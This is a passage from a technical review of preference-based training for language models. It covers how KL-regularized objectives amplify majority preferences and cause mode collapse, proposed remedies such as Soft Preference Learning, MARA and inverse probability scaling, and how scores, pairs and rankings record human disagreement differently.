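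The methods give different results when data are limited. With one hard label per pair, DPO overshoots the shared optimum. It must also extend its implicit reward to responses that nobody compared, and Yang and colleagues cite research in which this reward generalized worse than a separate reward model. Their remedy adds a margin to the DPO loss, which pushes winners and losers further apart. This improved quality, raising the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 28.9% to 32.6%.

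### From an 80% majority to a million to one

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a short proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, π\* does too, so the policy can't put all its probability on a single response. The proof is correct, but it doesn't bound how small those probabilities can get.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked this out for a divided population. When a share *p* of people prefer response *y* to response *y′*, the gap in reward is log(p/(1 − p)), and the formula gives

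$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

An 80/20 preference split means odds of 4 to 1. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability and beta is 0.1, the policy's odds are 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of beta between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. A beta of 1 would reproduce the 80/20 split.

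They also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a basic income and 10% tax cuts. If we read these shares as Plackett-Luce first-choice probabilities, a beta of 0.1 makes the model about 25,000 times as likely to answer with a higher minimum wage as with education and training.

Amplification can also hurt problem-solving. In another example from the same paper, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates. At a beta of 0.1, the policy would use coordinates in only about one of every 59 attempts, a serious handicap on a problem that only coordinates can solve.

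### Matching preferences instead of amplifying them

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. They trace it to the KL penalty, because it can occur even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The penalty also passes the reference model's biases on to the policy. Suppose the reference model suggests the houseplant nine times as often as the fern. Even at a beta of 1, the policy picks the fern in only 12% of choices between the two, though 55% of people prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues argue that stopping training early can't fully correct this, because the target itself is biased.

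Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty that would make the policy match people's first choices under the Plackett-Luce model: 39%, 32%, 26% and 2% for the gifts. Let *R*(π) be a bonus that depends on a response's probability. At the optimum of Σ πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)), a small shift of probability between two responses gains nothing, so rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) must be the same for every response. A matching policy also has rewards equal to log πᵢ plus a constant. Substituting this gives a differential equation with the solution

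$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constants don't affect the optimum, and the average of −log π is the policy's entropy. The matching objective is therefore average reward plus entropy, with no reference model.

The reference model also keeps the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with their objective, its perplexity, which is low for fluent text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty. They suspect this happens because there are so many possible texts, nearly all of them meaningless, and the reward model may still give those some probability. A conditional version keeps the entropy bonus for meaningful responses and heavily penalizes the rest. It reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. This divergence may fall without the responses becoming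 noticeably more varied, since it only measures how well the policy matches the reward model.

**Soft Preference Learning**, the method of Slocum and colleagues, keeps the reference model but separates its two effects. The KL penalty is a cross-entropy, which discourages responses the reference model finds unlikely, minus the policy's entropy. Giving each its own weight leads to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r/\alpha}$$

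where *H*(π) is the entropy and *H*(π, π_ref) the cross-entropy. Setting alpha equal to beta recovers the usual objective, while alpha at 1 and beta at 0 gives the one Xiao and colleagues derived. With beta at 0.1 and alpha at 0.2, the 80/20 split becomes about a thousand to one instead of a million to one. The feedback can still be pairs. The DPO loss needs only one change: alpha multiplies the policy's log ratio and beta the reference model's.

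The result is the DPO policy with a temperature of α/β applied to whole responses. Ordinary sampling temperature flattens the probabilities of one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and errors soon accumulate. In one example, the DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 started producing fragments of computer code halfway through a two-sentence story.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chat responses, and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. In all nine combinations, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling, and in six it also beat DPO with other sampling methods. Quality still fell when they raised alpha far enough.

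In a second experiment, they trained a Mistral-7B model on general preference data and sampled 128 attempts at each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a harder benchmark. Standard DPO did best on the easy and medium problems. On the hard GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning at a temperature of 1.2 beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts and matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. The extra variety helped when the model's usual approach failed and it had many more tries.

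The best results came with alpha between beta and 1, where the policy does not fully match people's preferences. Slocum and colleagues suggest that label noise is one reason. Raters of HH-RLHF disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, the split would be about 75 to 25, and a policy that matched it would give the worse response a quarter of the time. Sharpening the policy removes such mistakes by favoring the response most raters chose, as a majority vote would.

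This is a good reason to sharpen, but it doesn't require a beta of 0.1. Raising odds of 3 to 1 to the fifth power already reduces mistakes to one in 244, and the tenth power reduces them to about one in 59,000. Sharpening also removes a minority taste as readily as an error, and a 75/25 split in the labels looks the same in both cases. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for a match only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

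### Equal and nearly equal rewards

The narrowing doesn't depend on human disagreement. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from any reward *R* and compare two responses under the best policy:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

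If the reference model produces two responses equally often, then at a beta of 0.001, which is reportedly common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward model's scores are rarely accurate to within 0.1, so the choice between two good responses may depend on errors in the scores.

When two rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the responses keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever beta is. If the reference model suggests ferns fifteen times as often as toolkits and both earn a reward of 1, the best policy does the same. According to Dymetman, if correct responses earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, then as beta approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its incorrect responses filtered out. This policy may be narrow, but it has the same relative variety among correct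 answers as the model that training started from.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards to produce a more even target. Their method, **mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA)**, takes the responses in a batch that score above a threshold and picks as an anchor *z* the one the reference model finds most likely. Every response *y* above the threshold then receives the reward

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

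If the reference model gives the fern 40% and the toolkit 4%, then at a beta of 0.1 MARA makes the toolkit's reward 0.23 higher than the fern's, which is just enough to make the two equally likely. But MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, so an idea with a hundred acceptable wordings still gets a hundred times the probability of an idea with one.

In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for printing either 1 or 2. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favored. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often, and they were correct as often as runs with the ordinary objective.

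The gains in open-ended chat were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, another reinforcement learning method that rates each response relative to others for the same prompt. The table gives the scores on test prompts, where a different reward model measured quality.

| Method | Reward | Distinct kinds of response | Difference in meaning |
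|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct kinds are about 0.25, so only the last row stands out. Neither version of MARA recovered the lost difference in meaning. On two drug design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-reward molecules than the standard method, REINVENT, but broader measures of chemical variety hardly changed.

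### The dispute over forward and reverse KL

Reverse KL, the usual penalty, averages over the policy's responses, while forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's. Many researchers associate reverse KL with "mode seeking", or settling on one kind of response, and forward KL with "mass covering", or spreading over all of them. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) questions the field's focus on reverse KL, given that pass@k often falls during training on checkable answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse it reports under GRPO to reverse KL's mode seeking.

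GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. They point out that this intuition comes from fitting simple distributions that can't cover every mode, and that a flexible enough policy can reach a varied target under either direction. With a forward KL penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where Λ is the number, above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the reference model's ratio unchanged. The 2025 version of their paper concludes that coverage depends mainly on beta and on the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities, and less on the type of KL. The version for the ICLR conference, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, gives the type of penalty a larger role, since it affects both the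 shape of the target and the divergence that training minimizes. It still holds that both types favor a single high-reward region under common settings.

Applying the two formulas to the gifts supports the more cautious wording:

| Penalty | Beta | Fern | Houseplant | Toolkit | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 39.4% | 32.2% | 26.4% | 2.0% |
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | almost 0 |
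| Reverse KL | 0.01 | almost 100% | 2 in a billion | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 39.2% | 29.8% | 24.1% | 6.9% |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 82.5% | 10.9% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 98.1% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Both penalties concentrate probability on the fern as beta falls, but forward KL does so far more slowly. For two responses that start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 0.1 and a beta of 0.001, forward KL favors the higher-reward response by about 200 to one, while reverse KL favors it by more than 10⁴³ to one. The drawback is that forward KL also leaves more probability on the moving van.

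Besides serving as a penalty, forward KL can measure the distance to the target. Dymetman recommends this use, with the filtered reference model as the target, because forward KL penalizes a policy for leaving out any correct answer. The analysis of the forward penalty doesn't count against this use, since GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding the penalty isn't equivalent to minimizing forward KL to any fixed target. Xiao and colleagues also consider only the penalty when they find that replacing KL with another f-divergence (a broad family of measures that includes both directions of KL) doesn't remove the bias toward the reference model.

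The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the policy can't represent the target. Dymetman built a toy model in which a sequence of three symbols is correct if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chose each symbol based only on the previous one, so the last symbol couldn't depend directly on the first. At a beta of 0.2, the usual objective put 97% of the probability on three sequences that repeat one symbol, and at 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. The same restricted policy could have come much closer to the filtered reference model, but only by producing more incorrect sequences. The policy that minimized forward KL was correct 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the starting model.

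### Collapse on the way to the target

When all correct answers earn the same reward, the target keeps their original proportions, yet the runs that printed only 1s or only 2s lost one of two equally good answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve the KL penalty. They consider a policy that chooses among a few outcomes through a softmax and follows the gradient of its expected reward. The ratio of two outcomes' probabilities then changes at the rate

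$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where the advantage *a* is an outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. Of two equally good outcomes, the more common one gets the bigger push, which makes it more common still.

Suppose a policy suggests the fern 30% of the time, the toolkit 20% and the van 50%, and the reward is 1 for the fern and the toolkit and 0 for the van. Solving the equation numerically shows that when the van's share has fallen to 1%, the fern has 82% and the toolkit 17%. The fern has gone from 1.5 times as likely as the toolkit to 4.8 times as likely, whereas filtering out the van would have kept the ratio at 1.5.

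Sinha and colleagues conclude that expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the regularization, but their theorem leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, the pull back toward the reference model grows as the policy moves away, and the resting point is π\*. Expected reward alone doesn't favor the fern either, because, as Dymetman notes, every mixture of correct answers achieves the maximum. The narrowing comes from the path gradient ascent takes through a softmax. An update that raised each response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage would leave the ratio of ferns to toolkits unchanged.

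Experiments confirm that the training path affects the final policy. Sinha and colleagues trained a policy to cross a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training but ended up at the endpoint with 35 routes almost 100% of the time, whereas treating all routes equally would have given odds of only 5 to 1. Dymetman gave the toy model enough memory to represent its target exactly, but it still collapsed at low beta when training started from the base model. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate beta reduced the collapse substantially.

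The cause of lost diversity therefore depends on the reward. A reward model's scores almost never tie exactly, so at low beta the target is already narrow, and better optimization makes the policy narrower. This is the usual case in preference training. With correct-or-incorrect rewards, the target preserves whatever variety the reference model had among correct answers, so any further loss must come from the training path or the limits of the policy.

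Sinha and colleagues' remedy, **inverse probability scaling**, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the factor *p* in the expected update, which becomes rᵢ − pᵢ Σrₖ and reaches zero when each probability is proportional to its reward. Their version of GRPO uses each outcome's frequency in the sampled group in place of the probability, with a lower limit so that rare outcomes don't get enormous weights.

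The trained model was tested on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers. Each figure is the share of those answers that the model found, averaged over five runs.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes from interventions | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs for DNA interactions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

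The gains are large but sensitive to the settings. On the causal task, the score ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the lower limit, and the table shows the best result. The drug design results are harder to interpret. On one task, Sinha and colleagues found 1,478 high-reward molecules where REINVENT found one. GX-Chen and colleagues report about 5,400 for REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold. Their REINVENT runs found the first hundred in about 1,400 evaluations, and Sinha and colleagues allowed 5,000, so the two baselines can't have been equivalent.

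Inverse probability scaling suits puzzles better than preferences. It needs rewards with a meaningful zero, but Bradley-Terry rewards are fixed only up to a constant. Adding 1 to every gift's score would give the van a target of 0%, and adding 2 would give it 8%, even though both sets of scores predict the same human choices. The method also requires a way to tell when two samples are the same outcome. If every response in a group is a different text, they all have the same frequency, and the method reduces to ordinary GRPO.

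## What scores, pairs and lists record when people disagree

Scores, pairs and lists can lead to the same policy when one underlying reward explains everyone's choices. When people want different things, each format loses different information about their disagreement, so the same population can produce different policies depending on which format developers use.

### How strongly people prefer a response

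A forced choice between two responses records only which one a person prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer a fern to a toolkit by 0.1 on a satisfaction scale, and 40% prefer the toolkit by 1.0. The fern wins 60% of comparisons and comes first in 60% of rankings, yet the toolkit gives people 0.34 more satisfaction on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when people's rewards differ, nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences. DPO instead orders responses by Borda count, which measures how often each response wins against the others.

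The Bradley-Terry model turns shares of wins into strengths by assuming that people make noisy judgments of a single shared reward. If everyone slightly but reliably preferred one response to another, that response would win nearly every comparison, and the model would infer a large gap in strength.

Annotators can also report how strongly they prefer a response, for example by marking it as slightly or much better. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites HelpSteer2-Preference, which used such labels to shift the required score gap or to give strong preferences more weight. Some methods instead fit a scale to the preference data. The paper cautions against treating that scale as a measure of annotation noise, because people may disagree over a vague task or have different tastes. Differences in response length can also change the fitted scale even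 when the strength of preference stays the same.

Scores can record both strength and disagreement if several people rate each response. A fern rated 5, 5, 1 and 1 has the same average as a candle rated 3 by everyone, but a much larger spread. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use this spread to choose among candidate responses without retraining the model. Their rule replaces the average with a value that gives low ratings extra weight:

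$$V=-\frac{1}{b}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-bR_i}\Big)$$

where *R* is a rating, *n* the number of raters and *b* the strength of the aversion to risk. With *b* at 1, the fern gets 1.7 and the candle 3.0, so the rule picks the candle. This suits a system that must give everyone one acceptable answer, but it works against output diversity because it avoids the responses that divide people.

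Developers who want variety also need to know who gave which rating. If the fern and the toolkit both receive 5, 5, 1 and 1, the same two people may like both gifts, or two may like the fern and the other two the toolkit. Offering both gifts satisfies all four people only in the second case, but the two cases look identical without the raters' names.

### Three explanations for an even split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices can't reveal why people disagree. In their model, a person may prefer the first response, prefer the second, or give a "non-binary" answer, which covers ties, refusals and responses the person can't compare. When the format forces a choice, people in the last group pick at random.

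Three quantities describe a comparison. The first, μ, is the share who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. The second, τ, measures persistent disagreement, as the variance between people in their average answer. The third, α, is the share of non-binary responses. The probability that a forced choice goes to the first response is (1 + μ)/2, which depends only on μ. Any values of the other two fit the same data if they satisfy

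$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

If the fern beats the houseplant in 55% of comparisons, μ is 0.1. Two very different populations could produce the same forced choices. In one, 90% of people have no preference and the other 10% all prefer the fern. In the other, nobody is indifferent, and 55% firmly prefer the fern while 45% firmly prefer the houseplant.

An even split has at least three explanations:

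| Population | Forced choices for the first response | One person gives the same answer twice | People who choose neither when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The right response depends on the kind of disagreement. Developers could average out the choices of people who waver between answers, but averaging over two opposed camps can leave half the population with an answer it dislikes. Saravanan and colleagues proved that if two populations produce the same forced choices, any test that uses only those choices to tell them apart has an error rate of at least 50% on one of them.

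Asking people the same question twice reveals persistent disagreement between them. The rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals τ/2. Letting people choose "neither" reveals α. Developers need both methods, because repeated labels alone can't distinguish the first row from the third, and the "neither" option alone can't distinguish the first from the second.

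Repeated labels only work if a person's two answers are independent, apart from that person's stable preferences. Someone who guesses and then remembers the guess will appear to have a firm preference. The method also needs many labels. With the gaps that Saravanan and colleagues used in their simulations, their 95% guarantee for a single pair would require about 36,000 forced choices, 9,000 repeated pairs of labels and 570 labels with the extra option. In the simulations, the combined method reliably identified all three cases with 512 forced choices and at most 64 of each other kind, but that is still far more than the one or few labels most pairs receive. Saravanan and colleagues propose collecting repeats on a small subset. This would make it easier to learn how common each kind of disagreement is than to explain the disagreement on any one prompt.

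The DPO loss requires a winner and a loser, so ties need separate treatment. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to include them. A simpler approach is to give tied responses a soft label of 0.5, which sets the target gap between their scores to zero. But annotators who split evenly between two responses also produce a label of 0.5, so this loss treats indifference and strong disagreement the same way.

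A tie is also different from incomparability. If someone considers the fern and the toolkit exactly equal, adding a free bag of soil to the fern should make them prefer it. Someone who finds the two hard to compare, because one is decorative and the other useful, may remain undecided even with the soil. A single "neither" button records both judgments the same way. Numerical scores can't represent the second person's judgment, because any two numbers are either equal or ordered.

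### What a third response adds

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that binary comparisons mix the preferences of hidden groups in a way that developers can't undo without richer feedback. They therefore argue for the "necessity of ternary preferences", meaning judgments over three responses. In *TODO*, "ternary" instead means a third outcome for two responses.

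Two populations can split 50/50 on every pair of gifts and still differ in their first choices. In one example, half of the first population ranks the fern first, the houseplant second and the toolkit third, and the other half has the reverse order. Half of the second population ranks the fern first, then the toolkit, then the houseplant, and the other half has the reverse order. When people choose the best of all three, half of the first population picks the toolkit and nobody in the second does. To offer each population its two most popular gifts, a model needs to suggest the fern and the toolkit to the first, and the fern and the houseplant to the second.

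Pairs could show the same thing if developers recorded who made each choice and asked everyone about all three pairs. The information is lost because the choices are anonymous and isolated. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of DPO that infer hidden types of annotators while training a policy for each type.

Disagreement can also leave pairwise data that no set of scores fits. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any three responses must cancel:

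$$\log\frac{p_{ab}}{1-p_{ab}}+\log\frac{p_{bc}}{1-p_{bc}}+\log\frac{p_{ca}}{1-p_{ca}}=0$$

Preferences that form a cycle break this rule. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that preferences with a consistent order can break it too, and uses the size of the violation to measure how far the data are from fitting any scores. If the fern beats the houseplant 60% of the time and the houseplant beats the toolkit 60% of the time, the fern must beat the toolkit 69% of the time under the model. If the real figure is 55%, the majority preferences still have a consistent order, but the sum is 0.61 instead of 0. A larger network can't remove this error, because it comes from giving each response a single score.

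### Several reward functions instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward with a weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that favor one response equals the share of people who prefer it. If 55% of people prefer the fern to the houseplant, functions with 55% of the weight should score the fern higher. An approximate version limits the average squared difference between the weight and the share of people to ε.

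A single Bradley-Terry reward can also predict a 55% share, but a policy trained on it at low beta amplifies the majority's preference. With a calibrated set of reward functions, developers train one policy on each. Each policy can be narrow while the policies together remain varied. For each request, the system can sample one policy according to its weight, show answers from all of them, or pick the one that fits the user.

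The method needs soft labels but no information about who gave them. Halpern and colleagues proved that a set of reward models whose size grows in proportion to 1/ε is enough, regardless of population size. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every share known exactly, so they train reward models one at a time to reduce the remaining error.

Their best sets had lower calibration error than the best possible single deterministic reward. This is a weak baseline for calibration, because a deterministic reward can only predict that everyone or no one prefers a response. The comparison does not show how much the method improves on a single reward model that predicts probabilities.

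Halpern and colleagues also proved a limit on how much weight extreme reward functions can hold, but the limit is loose when people disagree often. Suppose the best single function contradicts a quarter of people's judgments. The theorem then allows functions that contradict more than three quarters of them to hold up to half the weight, even in a perfectly calibrated set.

Calibration also can't recover information that pairwise comparisons don't contain. In the example with two populations, the same set of reward functions would be perfectly calibrated for both. Half of the resulting policies might favor the toolkit, even though nobody in the second population would choose it first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many mixtures of preferences fit the same shares. They aim to find any calibrated set and don't claim to find the real groups.

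### When the same answer appears twice

Suppose half of all people prefer answer A, and the other half prefer B and its paraphrase B′. Everyone is indifferent between B and B′ and orders them at random if asked to rank them. In the Plackett-Luce model, each response has a weight equal to the exponential of its reward, and the chance of choosing a response is its share of the total weight. We can set the weights of B and B′ to 1 and call A's weight *w*.

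**First choices.** When people pick one answer from the three, A gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, so *w* is 2.

**All pairs.** Every pair splits evenly, so *w* is 1.

**Full rankings.** A comes first in half of the rankings and last in the other half. The average log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is

$$\tfrac12\log w-\log(w+2)-\tfrac12\log(w+1)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives 2w² + w − 2 = 0, so *w* is about 0.78. A scores lower than B because it loses two of the model's successive choices when it finishes last but wins only one when it finishes first.

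At a beta of 0.1, the best policy raises these weights to the tenth power. The last two columns show how often the policy would answer A if the reference model gave each of the three texts a probability of one third.

| Feedback | A's weight | Change in A's odds against B at a beta of 0.1 | A's share at a beta of 1 | A's share at a beta of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 2 | × 1,024 | 50% | 99.8% |
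| All pairs | 1 | × 1 | 33% | 33% |
| Full rankings | 0.78 | × 0.08 | 28% | 4% |

First choices and full rankings both use the whole list, but they push the policy in opposite directions. First choices give the ideal split at a beta of 1 and nearly eliminate B at a beta of 0.1. With full rankings, A can get less weight than B even when a majority prefers A. In the same calculation, this holds until 56% of people prefer A. Pairs leave the reference model's proportions unchanged.

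The problem can get worse when the policy generates the candidates, because the answers it produces most often will appear in many versions. With seven paraphrases of B, A's weight becomes 7 from first choices, 1 from pairs and 0.45 from full rankings. If the reference model produces all eight texts equally often and beta is 0.1, A's probability is almost 1 with first choices, one in eight with pairs and about one in 20,000 with full rankings. At a beta of 1, first choices would exactly restore the 50/50 split between the two ideas.

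These differences arise because the Plackett-Luce model assumes the **independence of irrelevant alternatives**, which means that the ratio between the chances of choosing two responses stays the same when other responses are added or removed. In the example, people choose A and B equally often when those are the only options but choose A twice as often as B when B′ is present, so no fixed weights can fit both sets of choices.

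Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show the same failure with real model responses in *RLHF and IIA*. Asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, GPT-3.5 typically gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. A reward model trained on pairs correctly learned that most annotators preferred GPT-4's style. A reward model trained on lists of one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses scored GPT-3.5 higher on new data, even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's style. If fewer than 75% of annotators prefer the longer style and they choose at random among the three longer answers, each of those answers gets fewer votes than the short one.

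Pairs avoid this failure, but duplicate responses can still distort a reward model trained on pairs. Suppose a toolkit beats a fern in 60% of comparisons and splits evenly with a cookbook, while the fern beats the cookbook 65% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit orders the gifts by their average share of wins, which puts the toolkit ahead of the fern by 55% to 52.5%. Adding a second wording of the cookbook suggestion, with no change in anyone's preferences, puts the fern ahead by 56.7% to 53.3%.

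*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes that adding a response similar to an existing one should not significantly change the learned rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that standard Bradley-Terry training fails this test, while a version that weights the comparisons passes if people's preferences change smoothly between similar responses. In the cookbook example, giving each wording half the weight puts the toolkit ahead again. Like embedding-based diversity measures, the method needs a reliable measure of similarity.

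### Ranked-choice models

Researchers have also proposed different models of how people choose from a list. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, set out a framework that can turn many of these choice models into training losses. Besides Plackett-Luce, which they call the multinomial logit model, they use a Mallows model. It assumes a central ranking of all responses and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. In their version, the chance of choosing response *i* from a list *S* is

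$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{\phi^{\,d_i}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{|S|-1}}$$

where *d* is the number of responses on the list that the central ranking places above *i*, and φ, between 0 and 1, sets how widely people's choices vary. The model uses order alone. In a choice between two responses, the better one wins with the same probability whether the two are almost equal or far apart. Tang and Feng suggest that this makes the model more robust to noisy feedback, and it did well in their training experiments.

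The model doesn't assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicates. Suppose the central ranking is fern, houseplant, toolkit, and φ is 0.5. People choosing between the fern and the toolkit pick the fern twice as often as the toolkit, but when the houseplant is added, they pick the fern four times as often as the toolkit. A second plant should take votes mainly from the first plant, yet here it increases the first plant's lead over the toolkit. The model doesn't account for which responses are similar. Tang and Feng mention the nested logit model, in which the random parts of people's preferences can be correlated. If a nested logit model grouped B with B′ and gave them the same random part, A would keep its 50%.

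Tang and Feng also distinguish the number of responses people see from the number they must rank. To rank all five responses, people have to order even the ones they like least, where the differences may be small and the labels unreliable. Asking for only the best two avoids this, but it doesn't record whether the third response was almost as good or useless, which matters if the policy should produce more than two kinds of answer.

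### How reliable judges are in each format

The format also affects how well model judges tell responses apart. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 sets of four responses. The responses in each set differ in style, for example in how formal, technical or concise they are. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that only that response suits. In a set that defines armed robbery, a terse, formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one fits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether a judge keeps the same ranking when the wording changes.

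| Judge | Format | Chose the better of two | Put the best of four first | Same order for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Trained scalar model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Scores one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Scores one at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

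The two large language models were more accurate when they ranked the whole list than when they scored each response separately. The small scalar model matched their best accuracy and was far more consistent. Zhou and Li attribute the inconsistency to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders in a single pass.

A judge fails the consistency test if it swaps two of the three responses that are not the best, even though the prompt sets no correct order among those three. A judge that ignored the prompt would be consistent, because it would give the same order every time, but it would choose correctly in only 50% of pairs and 25% of lists. The main weakness of all these judges is accuracy. Even the best put the wrong response first about half the time, so training on their scores could reward one style when users had asked for another. Zhou and Li did not test whether better results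 on the benchmark lead to better trained policies.

Joint ranking looked more stable than separate scoring in *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026), a study of models that reason about images. In each of four runs, the same language model judged the same 4,000 responses, eight for each of 500 prompts. The reward for a response varied less across runs when the judge ranked the correct responses together, with an average variance of 0.016, than when it scored each response separately, with an average variance of 0.026.

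Zhou and Li changed the wording of the prompt and required the whole order to stay the same, while Jia and colleagues repeated identical inputs and measured how far the rewards moved. A judge that ranked eight responses and alternated between two orders differing only in one neighboring pair would fail Zhou and Li's test completely, but its rewards would have a variance below 0.002 in Jia and colleagues' test. Jia and colleagues also let their judge place equally good responses in the same tier, so it never had to rank them arbitrarily.

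Part of their reduction may also come from how they calculate the reward. The judge compares only responses with correct final answers, and a response gets one point for every response in a lower tier and half a point for every other response in its own tier. They divide this total by the number of comparisons, then subtract the group's average. Incorrect responses always get a ranking reward of zero, and so does a correct response if it is the only one in its group, so these rewards can't vary between runs. The separate scores have no fixed zeros. The experiment therefore supports this system of joint ranking, but it can't show how much of the stability comes from seeing the responses together.

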